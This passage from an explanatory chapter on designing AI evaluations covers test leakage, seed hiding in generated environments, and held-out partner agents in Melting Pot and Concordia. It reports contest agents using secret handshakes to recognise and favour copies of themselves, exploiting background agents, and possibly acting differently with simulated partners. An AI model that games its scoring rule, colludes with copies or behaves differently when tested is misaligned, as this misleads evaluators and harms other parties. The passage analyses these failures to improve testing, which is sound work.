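where |F| is the number of tasks. With 1,000 tasks and 50 per round, the developer has seen 200 after four rounds, and the bound is 4B × 200/1,200, or about 0.67B. Once kt passes a third of |F|, the bound exceeds B and is uninformative. Here that happens in the seventh round.

Using fewer tasks slows the leak but makes each score noisier. For an agent that passes 70% of its tasks, the variance of a score on k tasks is about 0.21/k, as long as the tester's stock of tasks is much larger than k.

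| Tasks per round (k) | Standard error of one score | Bound after 1 round | Bound after 4 rounds | First round in which the bound exceeds B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 points | 0.04B | 0.15B | 34 |
| 50 | 6.5 points | 0.19B | 0.67B | 7 |
| 200 | 3.2 points | 0.67B | above B | 2 |

Every row has a drawback. With ten tasks, the tester can hardly tell a good agent from a mediocre one, and with 200, the guarantee no longer holds after the second round. The tester can avoid some of this by publishing only the total score and not the tasks, but this makes the result harder to check.

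The figures assume, as the proof does, that the developer's first belief carries as much weight as |F| earlier observations. The theorem as stated gives it a total weight of one observation, which would make the bound uninformative after a single round of 50. But actual losses may be far smaller than the bound. In the MMLU-Pro runs that the paper plots over time, with up to 32 tasks per round, the loss stayed in the thousandths on a scale from 0 to 1. This is probably because the tasks share a few skills, so a developer who specializes in some tasks still improves on others. When the tester also kept filling gaps in its test, the loss peaked and then fell, which is one reason to replace hidden scenarios on a schedule.

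### When announcing the test works better

The economist Edward Lazear studied the choice of what to keep secret in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), which compared exams with police patrols. If there are enough police or the fine is high enough, hiding their positions makes drivers slow down everywhere. If police are few and fines are low, drivers who don't know where the police are will speed on every road. Announcing the positions then at least slows traffic on the roads that the police watch.

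The same reasoning applies to the marketplace. Suppose preparing an agent for one kind of disturbance costs its developer c, failing a test on that kind costs the developer K, and the tester can test ten of the 100 kinds. If the tester keeps the ten secret, each kind has a 10% chance of being tested, so preparing for it is worthwhile only if 0.1K is more than c. If K is 20c, the developer prepares for all 100. If K is 5c, it prepares for none, and the tester would do better to announce the ten, because the developer would then prepare for those.

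Lazear concluded that schools should announce more of the exam to students who find learning hard and less to those who learn easily. By the same reasoning, secrecy suits a large company with a lot to lose from a bad score, while a published minimum may get more preparation from a small firm that would otherwise do none. A tester who can neither test much nor attach consequences to the result has little to gain from secrecy.

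*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer, 2018) studies hidden weights. The tester names two possible sets of weights for the reward and says that it will choose between them at random. According to Truong and colleagues' summary in their paper on private benchmarks, this can beat the best open scheme if the party being tested dislikes risk and knows better than the tester which kind of work comes easily to it.

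Keeping a test's weights secret is better than publishing them only if the developer is cautious and the tester doesn't know which skill the developer finds easier. Suppose the test measures fraud detection and speed, with weights of 80 and 20 or the reverse, each equally likely. A cautious developer works on both in case either gets the higher weight. A developer who cares only about its average score acts as if the weights were 50 and 50, so the tester might as well publish those. And if the tester knows which skill the developer finds easier, it can publish weights that offset the difference, which also gets the developer to work on both but without making it bear a risk.

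### Public design and private content

Truong and colleagues propose that testers publish an AI benchmark's design but keep its content private. The design is what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so, while the content includes the questions, answers and scoring thresholds. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly distinguishes openness about procedure, which can improve accountability, from openness about test items, which can speed up contamination.

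The SAT is the American college admission exam. The College Board, which runs it, keeps live questions confidential and supervises the exam, but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades in different groups of students. A university can therefore judge whether the SAT is useful without seeing the next exam. Secrecy is easier with the SAT than with AI tests, as Truong and colleagues note, because students remember only a little of what they see, while the owner of a commercial model could store every question.

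In its Face Recognition Vendor Test, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs companies' algorithms on images that the companies never see, and often keeps the images secret even after the evaluation ends. It publishes its protocols, detailed error rates and analyses of how errors differ between demographic groups. Any company may take part, and NIST tests them all on the same data under the same conditions. Since outsiders can't inspect the images, the test's credibility depends largely on their trust in NIST, which is a government institute and doesn't sell face recognition.

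Some private testers have a conflict of interest. Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, also ranks models on its own hidden tests. Truong and colleagues warn that the training data it sells could share patterns with its tests, which would favor its customers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* also argues that hidden evaluations by such companies bring risks, even if they reduce contamination. Publishing a test's design does not remove the conflict, because outsiders cannot see whether the hidden questions match the design.

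Stanford AIMS Lab suggests a partial check in which the tester publishes practice tests meant to measure the same ability as the private one. If public scores usually predict private scores well, a model that does much worse on the private test than its public score predicts has probably been tuned to the practice material. The chapter presents this as an aspiration, since nobody has yet turned it into a precise guarantee. The check would also require results from many models to establish how public and private scores normally relate, and a developer who tunes to both tests would pass.

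### When designing to the test is improvement

Secrecy is unnecessary if a test covers everything that matters in use, because a developer who designs to it is then improving the product. IIHS's crash tests on both sides of the car are a good example. In the model of Truong and colleagues, a tester who chooses tasks with frequencies exactly proportional to their importance loses nothing when the developer learns the distribution. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety program, can likewise publish the range of conditions that its tests cover.

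Some evidence also suggests that optimizing for benchmarks has done limited damage. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' capabilities twice, first from nine benchmarks that AI companies had optimized for and then from ten that they had not, using a shared benchmark to link the two scales. The first estimates were higher by 0.12 units on average, which the paper considers small. Most of the optimization may therefore have led to real improvement. But the comparison can't rule out tuning that raised scores on both groups of benchmarks without helping users, because it doesn't include performance in use.

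The objection supports publishing the distribution, but not a short list of scenarios, because a developer can memorize 100 scenarios even if together they represent the market perfectly. The scoring rule also has to be right, since New York's hospitals were treating real patients and still found a way to improve their scores without improving care. The tester also needs evidence that the coverage is complete, which can come only from outside the test, for example from complaints and incident reports.

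Even complete coverage would not last in a marketplace, because dishonest sellers adapt too. Once most shopping agents can handle the 100 known kinds of disturbance, dishonest sellers make the most money from kinds the agents have not practiced on. A crash barrier does not adapt to stronger cars, so a car-safety tester can publish far more of its test than a marketplace tester can.

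## Generating fresh environments for learning agents

If a tester publishes a scenario generator and hides only the seeds, the scenarios must be varied enough that practicing on them teaches a general skill. Researchers have measured how much variety this takes, mostly with agents that learn to play simple video games.

These agents use reinforcement learning. An agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward based on the outcome, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. Training usually takes millions of steps in a simulator and produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

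An agent can collect a high reward without learning to play the game in general. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) points out that in the standard collection of Atari games, the agent always started in the same state and the same sequence of actions always had the same outcome. A program could therefore search for one good sequence of button presses and replay it. A program called Brute did this without looking at the screen. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) reports that Brute beat the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

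Testers can defeat a fixed sequence of button presses by adding a little randomness, for example by changing the starting position or sometimes repeating the agent's previous action. But an agent that has memorized where everything is in a maze can still find its way from a different starting point. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues found that such randomness does not necessarily prevent overfitting, or even reveal it.

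Researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated mazes. Whatever the number, the best agents earned the highest possible reward on their training mazes, but those trained on only ten did badly on new ones. The researchers then randomly switched which objects in each training maze gave a reward and which gave a penalty, so that there was no general rule to learn. Agents with few training mazes still earned nearly the highest possible reward on them, purely by memorizing. An agent can therefore score almost perfectly on mazes it has seen without learning anything that helps it on new ones.

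### How many levels close the gap

Researchers can measure this kind of overfitting by training an agent on levels generated from n seeds, then comparing its scores on those levels with its scores on fresh ones. Repeating this for several values of n shows how the generalization gap changes with the number of training levels.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues drew such curves for CoinRun, a game they designed for the purpose. A character starts at the left of the level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The researchers trained two kinds of neural network, the simple Nature-CNN and the deeper IMPALA-CNN, and averaged each result over 10,000 plays.

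| Training levels | Training levels solved (IMPALA) | New levels solved (IMPALA) | Gap in points (IMPALA) | Gap in points (Nature) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 | 32.7 |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 18.9 | 27.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 12.9 | 23.2 |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 1.8 | 11.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | −0.2 | 0.8 |

The deeper network needed about 4,000 levels to nearly close the gap, and the simpler one about 16,000. The number needed also depends on the game. In a maze game from the same paper, agents trained on 16,000 mazes still did 11.7 points worse on new ones, and the gap disappeared only at 128,000.

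In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained a simulated arm to throw a ball into a box. Five training seeds were enough for it to handle new box positions. When the researchers put out five boxes and rewarded only throws into a designated one, agents overfitted even with 100 seeds. A tester therefore can't assume that the number of seeds that was enough for one test will be enough for another, and has to measure again how performance on unseen seeds changes with the number of training seeds.

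In 2019, OpenAI researchers extended the method to 16 games in the Procgen benchmark. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In one experiment, the levels always came in the same order, as in a conventional video game. Agents seemed to make progress, getting through the first several levels in most games, but when the order became random, it turned out they had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

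The Procgen paper recommends training on 500 levels, or 200 in an easier mode, because plotting the full generalization curve for every new method would take too much computing. Since 500 is close to the point where agents start to generalize, the gap between training and test scores is partly a result of this limit. The gap is useful for comparing learning methods when all of them have too few training levels. A developer with free access to the generator could train on far more levels and show hardly any gap.

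The rules also depend on honesty. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes the standard easy-mode procedure, in which agents train on levels 0 to 199 and are tested on levels 200 and up. This works among researchers who want to know whether their method generalizes, but a commercial developer could generate the test levels and train on them, as with Sophon's public seeds.

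### The gap in 2026

Agents restricted to 200 training levels still overfit. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on all 16 Procgen games with sharper images than the original 64 by 64 pixels. On their scale, 0 is roughly what random play earns and 1 is the best possible score. Most agents scored about 0.9 on their training levels. On new levels, the usual IMPALA network scored at most 0.527. A modified network with the sharpest images did best, scoring 0.674 on new levels, 0.23 below its score on training levels. With the coarsest images, the same network's gap was about 0.3, so part of the apparent failure to generalize came from agents not seeing small objects clearly.

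To judge how much skill carried over to new levels, a tester needs to know what an agent would score by acting at random, not just the gap between its scores on training and new levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, a preprint by a single researcher with limited computing, measured this random score for eight Procgen games. One of them, Heist, pays 10 points for completing a level and nothing otherwise. In the longer of two training setups, agents completed 69% of their training levels and 30% of new ones, while random play completed about 32% of the same new levels. There was therefore no sign that any skill had carried over, though the agents' two scores alone might suggest that nearly half of it had.

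Keshari also shows that the score depends on how the agent chooses actions from its policy. A policy gives each possible action a probability, and the agent can either sample an action from those probabilities or always take the most probable one. In the game Miner, the same trained agents scored 5.93 on new levels when they sampled and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, while random play scored 1.17. The tester should therefore fix the method before the test, or let the developer choose it before handing over the agent.

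### When generated levels differ from real ones

Testing an agent on fresh seeds can't show how it handles anything the generator leaves out. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this problem clearly in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* by testing agents on levels from another source.

The researchers studied human-designed levels of four games and wrote a level generator for each game, with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. Agents trained on a new level in every episode, either at a fixed difficulty or at one that rose when the agent won and fell when it lost. The researchers then tested the agents on 30 generated levels at each of two difficulties and on five human-designed levels per game. The results below show the share of the maximum score earned by the agents that scored highest on the hardest generated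 levels.

| Game | Hardest generated levels | Five human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 63% | 45% to 76% |
| Zelda | 66% | 11% to 47% |
| Boulderdash | 28% | 10% to 20% |
| Frogs | 57% | 0% on all five |

In Frogs, the player crosses roads and rivers to reach a goal at the top of the screen. The agents won 57% of the hardest generated levels, which they had not trained on, but never won a human-designed level. They met a new level in every training episode, so they had no small fixed set to memorize, and a tester who drew fresh seeds would have found little or no generalization gap. If the human-designed levels represent actual use, the deployment gap is 57 percentage points.

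To find out why the games differed, Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 levels for each and grouped them by similarity. The human-designed Solarfox levels fell within groups of generated ones, and the agents did about as well on most of the human-designed levels as on the generated ones. One human-designed Frogs level had a river in the starting row, a layout the generator never produced.

The researchers conclude that success on human-designed levels depends heavily on the design of the generator. This is plausible, but their similarity measure explains only some of the results. The agents also lost the other four Frogs levels, even though these were close to a small group of generated ones, and the researchers say they do not know exactly why. In Boulderdash, all five human-designed levels were far from anything the generator made, but the agents still collected some of the points.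 The Solarfox result also comes from a single trained agent.

A tester can protect against this by keeping a small set of scenarios that did not come from the generator. In the marketplace, these could be reconstructions of real customer complaints. Five levels were enough to reveal a serious problem in Frogs, but they would be far too few to measure a modest difference.

### Why a trillion scenarios can be too few

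Driving simulation is a practical use of scenario generators, because dangerous situations are rare on real roads and costly to stage. Suppose a tester wants to know how driving software responds when another car cuts in ahead. If the generator uses ten values each for the gap between the cars, the other car's speed and the wetness of the road, it can produce 10³ = 1,000 scenarios. A developer can train on all of them, so hiding the seeds gives no protection. With 12 such parameters, there are a trillion (10¹²) scenarios, and a developer running 1,000 per second would need about 32 years to run each one once.

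With the larger number of scenarios, a developer can't store an answer to each one, but that number greatly overstates how varied the test is. Suppose eight of the 12 parameters change only appearances, such as car color, and the other four each have three ranges that call for different driving. The software then has to handle 3⁴ = 81 different situations. The eight cosmetic parameters are still useful because they catch flaws such as braking only for red cars, but they don't add situations that call for different driving.

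Even when all 12 parameters matter, a particular weakness may depend on only a few of them. If the software fails at one combination of values for three parameters, a random scenario has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing that combination. A developer who trains on 3,000 random scenarios has a 95% chance of encountering it. Finding such a weakness among the trillion scenarios therefore takes only about three times as much practice as going through the original 1,000.

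The way the gap changes with the number of training levels is a better guide to a generator's variety than the number of levels it can produce. CoinRun accepts 2³² seeds, about 4.3 billion, but the deeper network nearly closed the gap after training on one in a million of them. This measure doesn't show what the generator leaves out, however. The generators of Justesen and colleagues could produce around 10²⁴ levels at high difficulty, but the one for Frogs could not place a river in the starting row, however many seeds were used.

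Variety also matters in the material that agents learn from. Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, trained agents partly on recordings of earlier play. In two Procgen games, the diversity of the recordings mattered more than the quality of the play. A developer with a limited budget for practice may gain more from a wider range of scenarios than from perfect solutions to a few.

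### Which scenarios to draw

A tester of self-driving software can hide whole routes or randomize the details of known maneuvers. If a hidden route runs through a public simulated town, the developer can rehearse every street and junction, and only their order will be new. A hidden town tests more, but outsiders can't check its maps and road signs for mistakes. Randomized maneuvers make it easier to see what the software can't handle, because the tester can compare failures at different gaps and speeds.

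The simplest way to randomize is to give every combination of parameter values the same probability. The score is then hard to interpret, because real traffic doesn't contain all combinations equally often. If the tester instead weights scenarios by how often they occur on the road, the score estimates performance in use, but dangerous scenarios are rarely drawn. If one cut-in in 1,000 is dangerous, a test with 1,000 randomly drawn cut-ins contains one dangerous one on average.

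The tester can get around this by drawing 500 dangerous cut-ins and 500 ordinary ones, then weighting the results by their real frequencies. If the software fails in 100 of the dangerous cases and none of the ordinary ones, the estimated failure rate is

0.001 × 20% + 0.999 × 0% = 0.02%.

The 20% figure for dangerous cut-ins is fairly reliable, but the total is not. Even with no failures in 500 ordinary cut-ins, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.6%, which is 30 times the estimate. The tester should report the two results separately unless there are enough runs to measure ordinary failures too.

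Adversarial sampling uses the results of earlier runs to search for scenarios in which the software fails. A good search can find a rare weakness in far fewer runs than random drawing. But the share of runs that end in failure depends on how hard the tester searched, so it doesn't estimate how often the software will fail on the road. Comparing two products this way can also be misleading, since the search may work better on one product than the other. The method works best for finding weaknesses, which the tester can then measure with random draws.

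### Hidden ranges and impossible scenarios

The tester may also hide the range of a parameter. The published generator might produce gaps of 10 to 50 meters while the hidden test includes gaps of 5 meters. This shows whether the software can cope with conditions outside its practice material, but a lower score could come from either the new scenarios or the new range. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau distinguish between generalizing to new cases under the same simulator settings and generalizing to different settings. To measure both, a tester needs one fresh set within the published range and another outside it. If the software passes 95% of known scenarios, 90% of fresh ones within the range and 70% of fresh ones outside it, the generalization gap is 5 points, and the other 20 come from the change of range. The hidden range also has to occur in real driving, or the software loses points for something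 that doesn't matter.

Some random scenarios will be impossible. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* estimates that more than 99% of levels in each Procgen game are solvable, so impossible levels lower the best achievable score by less than one percentage point. In a driving test with random pedestrians, the share of impossible scenarios could be much larger. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 meters per second squared needs about 12 meters to stop, even with no reaction time, so it can't stop in time if someone steps out 5 meters ahead.

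A tester might remove impossible scenarios by running a reference driver and discarding every scenario in which it crashes. This would also remove scenarios that are merely too hard for the reference driver, so the test could never show that a product handles them better. Checking whether a crash was physically avoidable solves this problem, but the check has to cover the whole scenario. Even if no driver could stop in time once a pedestrian appeared, a careful driver might have slowed down earlier and avoided the crash.

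### How many test seeds give a stable score

If the software passes about 70% of scenarios, the standard error of its score is 4.6 percentage points with 100 independent test scenarios, 0.9 with 2,500 and 0.5 with 10,000. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau used 100 test seeds, Trumpp and colleagues ran 2,500 test episodes, and Cobbe and colleagues ran 10,000. A test with 100 seeds can reveal severe overfitting, like that in CoinRun with 100 training levels, but can't reliably detect a gap of 5 points.

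Keshari compared two kinds of network on new Heist levels and found that the result could depend on which levels were drawn. The difference between the same agents was statistically significant on one random draw (p = 0.028) but not on another (p = 0.27). Keshari therefore fixed the seeds for each draw and averaged over three draws.

For a fixed number of runs, the score is most stable when every run uses a different scenario. Repeating a scenario is much less useful, because it averages out the luck in a single run but doesn't correct for having drawn unusually easy scenarios. To compare several products, the tester should run them all on the same hidden scenarios, so that an easy draw helps every product.

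## Holding out the other agents in a simulation

In a marketplace, an agent's results depend on how the buyers and sellers around it behave. A tester can therefore set a new problem by changing those buyers and sellers, while keeping the goods and rules the same. Suppose a shopping agent opens every negotiation with an insultingly low offer and has practiced only with sellers who tolerate them. The test becomes much harder if the tester brings in sellers who refuse to deal with anyone who has insulted them once.

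Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, turned this idea into a suite of tests for learning agents. They argue that it also saves work, because any trained agent can serve as a new problem for other agents, whereas creating a single new environment is like designing a computer game.

### Conventions that only copies share

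Agents that train only with copies of themselves can develop habits that are useless with anyone else. In Pure Coordination, one of the Melting Pot games, players choose a color and earn a reward when they meet someone who chose the same one. No color is better than another, so a group that trains together can settle on any of them. If two groups train separately with three colors available, every meeting within a group succeeds, but there is only a one-in-three chance that both groups settled on the same color. If they didn't, every meeting between them fails.

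The card game Hanabi allows more elaborate conventions. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a limited number of hints. Two copies of an agent could learn to use a hint about red cards to mean "discard your oldest card". They would score well together, but a partner who took the hint literally could ruin the game.

More training with copies doesn't reveal the problem, because the practice score keeps rising as the convention gets stronger. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues warn in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) that without a test of generalization, researchers can mistake agents' increasing overfitting to one another for progress.

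### How Melting Pot works

A Melting Pot test starts with a substrate, which is everything in the game except the players: the map, the objects and the rules. In the substrate Clean Up, for example, players earn rewards by picking fruit, but the fruit stops growing if the river gets too dirty, and nobody earns anything by cleaning it.

The developer has unlimited access to the substrate and may train agents in it by any method. The agents the developer submits are the focal population. The tester supplies a background population that these agents have never met. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population and specifies which players come from which population. In one Clean Up scenario, the focal agents join a group of altruists who clean the river. In another, the focal agents are the majority, and the background agents who join them never clean.

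The score is the per-capita return, the average reward of the focal players:

R̄ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m,

where m is the number of focal players and Rᵢ is the total reward that focal player i can expect in one game. If three focal players earn 12, 9 and 6, the score is 9, whatever the background players earn.

In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the background agents, which tests whether they still cooperate when a few strangers are present. In visitor mode, they are the minority and may have to adapt to the majority's customs. A third mode fills every place with copies of one focal agent to test what happens if everyone behaves that way, which exposes agents that rely on others to do part of the work.

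To create background agents, the designers first choose a behavior, such as cleaning the river only while others clean it. They then train agents with rewards for the relevant events in the game, and if necessary combine several trained behaviors with a short script. Finally, they watch each candidate for 10 to 30 games and reject those that don't behave as intended. Creating these agents is easier than the task the focal agents face, because the designers can reward exactly the behavior they want.

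Raw scores from different scenarios are hard to compare, because some partners are more generous than others. In *marl-jax* (Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar, 2023), a population trained on the substrate Daycare scored 66 points when its members played with one another. In the four test scenarios it scored 0.2, 0.9, 109 and 155. Subtracting each test score from the training score would give a large positive generalization gap in two scenarios and a large negative one in the other two, although the trained agents were the same throughout.

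To control for difficulty, Leibo and colleagues rescale the results in each scenario so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The agents that set this range include one that acts at random and an "exploiter", which they train directly on the test scenario to estimate what is achievable. The method is useful, but it fails when the exploiter learns badly. Agapiou and colleagues list several scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than random play, and note that this makes other agents' rescaled scores look too high.

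### What the first results showed

The 2021 version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, and version 2.0 has more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Some of the clearest overfitting in the first version came from agents trained to maximize the whole group's reward. In two games, they did about as well as selfish agents when playing among themselves, but their scores in the test scenarios were closer to random play. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had trained only with cooperators, so they never learned to deal with players who exploited them. In Clean Up, however, only the agents trained to maximize group reward did significantly better than random play.

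In the tests of version 2.0, agents failed to generalize at all in several groups of games, including one based on the video game Overcooked, in which players prepare meals in a shared kitchen. In one kitchen scenario, an agent that acted at random beat all the trained ones, because the background agents were competent cooks and the random agent mostly stayed out of their way, while the trained agents interfered. A developer who had only watched the trained agents play with each other would not have expected this.

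Agapiou and colleagues did not tune their learning methods carefully, so these scores reflect what standard methods achieved in 2022 rather than the best that was possible. Melting Pot results do not always involve unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024), for instance, reports scores on four Melting Pot games but leaves out the test scenarios, because the researchers were interested in cooperation within a trained team.

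### The 2023 contest and its secret handshake

A public contest tests the method harder, because the entrants want to win. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes one held in 2023 on four of the substrates. In the first phase, 73 teams submitted agents and received scores on 22 scenarios, which were public along with the code of their background agents. The organizers kept another 51 scenarios hidden. For ten days, teams could see their scores on 12 of these and adjust their agents. Each team then chose up to three of its submissions for the final evaluation on all 51.

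Teams had already received feedback on almost a quarter of the final test, so it was not entirely new to them. The organizers also concluded that the hidden scenarios may have resembled the public ones more than intended.

Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline in each phase, but they may not have been the same eight. The report doesn't give the rankings from the first two phases, so readers can't tell how far individual teams rose or fell. The steady count is weak evidence against severe overfitting to the public scenarios, particularly because only 23 of the 73 teams went on to the later phases.

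The winning entry used hand-written rules instead of learning. In a game about claiming territory, its agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. They identified any neighbor that didn't perform the same sequence as a background agent and tried to shoot it. Other teams also programmed their agents to recognize one another. One team's agents lined up at a meeting point in the game Clean Up within the first 30 steps, counted their teammates and divided the work.

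Developers wrote these handshakes on purpose as private conventions. The handshakes worked even alongside background agents that nobody had seen before, so better secrecy would not have exposed them. The developers had tuned their agents to the scoring rule, which counted only the focal players' rewards. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the background agents with low scores. In one recorded game, two focal agents eliminated the only background agent and then shared its territory.

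The average over four games also hid weaknesses. The top two teams did extremely well in a few games and very badly in others. The organizers suggest that later contests rank teams on each game separately, vary the scenarios more and measure how the other agents fare.

### The 2024 contest with language models

The successor contest used Concordia, a simulator in which agents act by writing text and another language model, the game master, decides what happens. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, and played games of trust on a reality show. Every entry ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so teams competed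 only on the software around it.

During two months of development, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. The 25 final entries then faced hidden scenarios with new background agents. Several entrants reported that their agents had scored much higher during development. The organizers consider overfitting a possible reason, but the hidden scenarios may also have been harder, since some included uncooperative partners. Entrants also complained that the organizers had changed the evaluation model during the contest. The report gives no development ranking, so the effect of moving from public to hidden scenarios is unclear here too.

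The partners changed again in a final round, where the five entries that did best on the hidden scenarios played with one another and with a baseline called the "rational agent". The table gives their Elo ratings, which estimate strength from wins and losses.

| Entry | Rank on hidden scenarios | Elo on hidden scenarios | Rank in final round | Elo in final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| megamind | 1 | 1588 | 6 | 1433 |
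| fluffyagent | 2 | 1577 | 2 | 1538 |
| super_agent | 3 | 1566 | 4 | 1476 |
| cgcal | 4 | 1564 | 1 | 1561 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 1562 | 3 | 1533 |
| rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 1477 | 5 | 1459 |

The leader, megamind, fell to last place, below a baseline that had finished 16th on the hidden scenarios. The fall is less dramatic than it looks. On the usual Elo scale, megamind's initial 24-point lead over cgcal means that it would win about 53% of their comparisons, almost a tie. In the final, cgcal's 128-point lead means that it would win about 68%. Three other ranking methods agreed on the top three finalists but put megamind fourth.

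The choice of ranking method mattered at least as much in the first round. Smith and colleagues ranked the same hidden-scenario results by five methods, and cgcal, the eventual winner, placed anywhere from second to thirteenth. Under two of the methods, it would have missed the final. A tester who uses hidden partners to eliminate weak agents should therefore let near-ties through.

The two agents' designs may explain why the order changed. According to their developers, megamind selected a personality to counter its opponents, while cgcal looked for common ground without neglecting its own profit. Megamind's approach may work better against simple background agents than against other strong entries, but nobody tested this explanation.

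Recognizing copies was less successful than in 2023. One entry could detect clones of itself and cooperate with them, and another changed its strategy if it detected colluders. They finished 20th and 23rd of 26, counting the baseline.

The scores, which averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, are an outdated measure of what language models can do. Smith and colleagues tested only one small model from 2024, and it sometimes failed to produce usable text.

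### How different the hidden partners are

Say an agent scores 0.9 with three types of partner and 0.4 with two others. If the tester draws the hidden population only from the first three types, the agent scores 0.9, even if every individual partner is new. If the population covers all five types equally, the score is

(3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.4) / 5 = 0.70.

A tester who picks three of the five types at random has a one-in-ten chance of picking exactly the three easy ones. The resulting population looks like a proper hidden test, with new partners and no leakage, but it overstates the agent's average score by 20 points.

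If the five partner types are a random sample of the many that an agent could meet, the standard error of the 0.70 is about 0.12, however many games the tester runs with each type. The tester can reduce it only by adding more types.

Training more partners may not make them more varied. Ten agents trained by one method with different random seeds could all play much the same way, or differ only in arbitrary conventions such as a preferred color. Melting Pot gets variety by rewarding different partners for different behaviors. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, where two players can each cooperate or take advantage of the other, the contest's public scenarios included partners who always cooperate, partners who never do, and partners who cooperate until the other player has cheated them one, two or three times. An agent that always cheats would profit from the partners who always cooperate,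 but would soon lose the cooperation of those who stop after being cheated.

Concordia's organizers likewise based their background agents on familiar patterns of human behavior, such as naive altruism and stubbornness, so these agents covered only the patterns the organizers thought of. In the final round, rival teams' entries added strategies that the organizers had not designed.

A tester can roughly check the diversity of the partners by comparing how several tested agents score with each one. If each agent scores the same with partner A as with partner B, the two partners probably count as one type for the test, even if their code is completely different. An untested agent could still score differently with them.

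### Partners who are people

None of the scores from the two contests involved human partners, although many deployed agents will deal with people. Success against people in competitive games is a poor guide to how well an agent will work with them. Leibo and colleagues point out that researchers used held-out agents to measure progress in games such as StarCraft II, and the resulting systems eventually beat human professionals. But in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, some strategy guarantees a certain result against any opponent, so an agent can do well without understanding whom it is playing. Pure Coordination has no such strategy, because for any color the agent picks, some partner will pick another.

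In Overcooked, a person might hesitate, change plans halfway or expect the other cook to step aside. In Hanabi, people bring conventions from earlier games with friends. A background population of trained agents may show none of these behaviors. A tester can find out how much this matters by testing a few agents with both the background population and people. If two agents score 0.8 and 0.7 with the background population but 0.5 and 0.6 with people, the background scores are too high and rank the agents in the wrong order. Testing with people is expensive, so it makes sense to do it for a small sample of agents and use the background population for the rest.

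### Hidden agents in a simulated marketplace

Market simulations already mix tested agents with others. In the second-hand market of Wang, Shi and colleagues, the tested model runs only 20 of the 100 agents, a setup called visitor mode in Melting Pot. But the other 80 agents are public, and since one model runs them all, they may represent only a few types of partner.

To use such a market for a release decision, a tester could keep the public simulator and replace the 80 agents with hidden ones. Some of the hidden agents could be scripted, such as a seller who promises the same phone to two buyers. Others could run on different language models, with different instructions about patience, honesty and profit. The tester could model a third group on real complaints and negotiation records. As with generated levels, an agent under test can learn the quirks of a single source. Some agents may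 also recognize simulated partners and behave differently with them.

The score also depends on how common each type is. For the agent in the example above, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.5w, where w is the share of partners from the two difficult types. The score is 0.85 if those types make up 10% of the market and 0.60 if they make up 60%. If the tester doesn't know the right share, it is better to publish a score for each type than a single average, so that buyers can weight the scores by the proportions in their own market.

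The tested agent's own market share is a harder proportion to choose. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company. Its cars may be a small minority on the road at first and the majority later, and the share could change suddenly if a competitor recalled its product.

Suppose 100 buyers in a marketplace each want one of ten discounted phones, and the tested agent is faster than any other kind of buyer. If five buyers use the agent, all five get a phone. If 50 use it, only ten do, and the success rate falls from 100% to 20%. A test with a few copies of the agent would be accurate on the day of release but badly wrong a year later if the product sold well. The tester should therefore run the simulation several times, varying the share of buyers who use the agent and including a run in which all of them do.

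The buyers who use other agents also lose out. With no copies of the tested agent in the market, 100 equally fast buyers competing for ten phones each have a 10% chance of getting one. With five copies, the other 95 buyers compete for the remaining five phones, and each has a chance of about 5%. With 50 copies, the other buyers get nothing. A per-capita return for the tested agent alone would not show this loss, and it didn't in the 2023 contest. Publishing the background agents' results next to it would show the loss, and would also expose a developer whose agents recognize one another and give each other better prices. Runs with only one copy are another check, because a single copy has no others to recognize.

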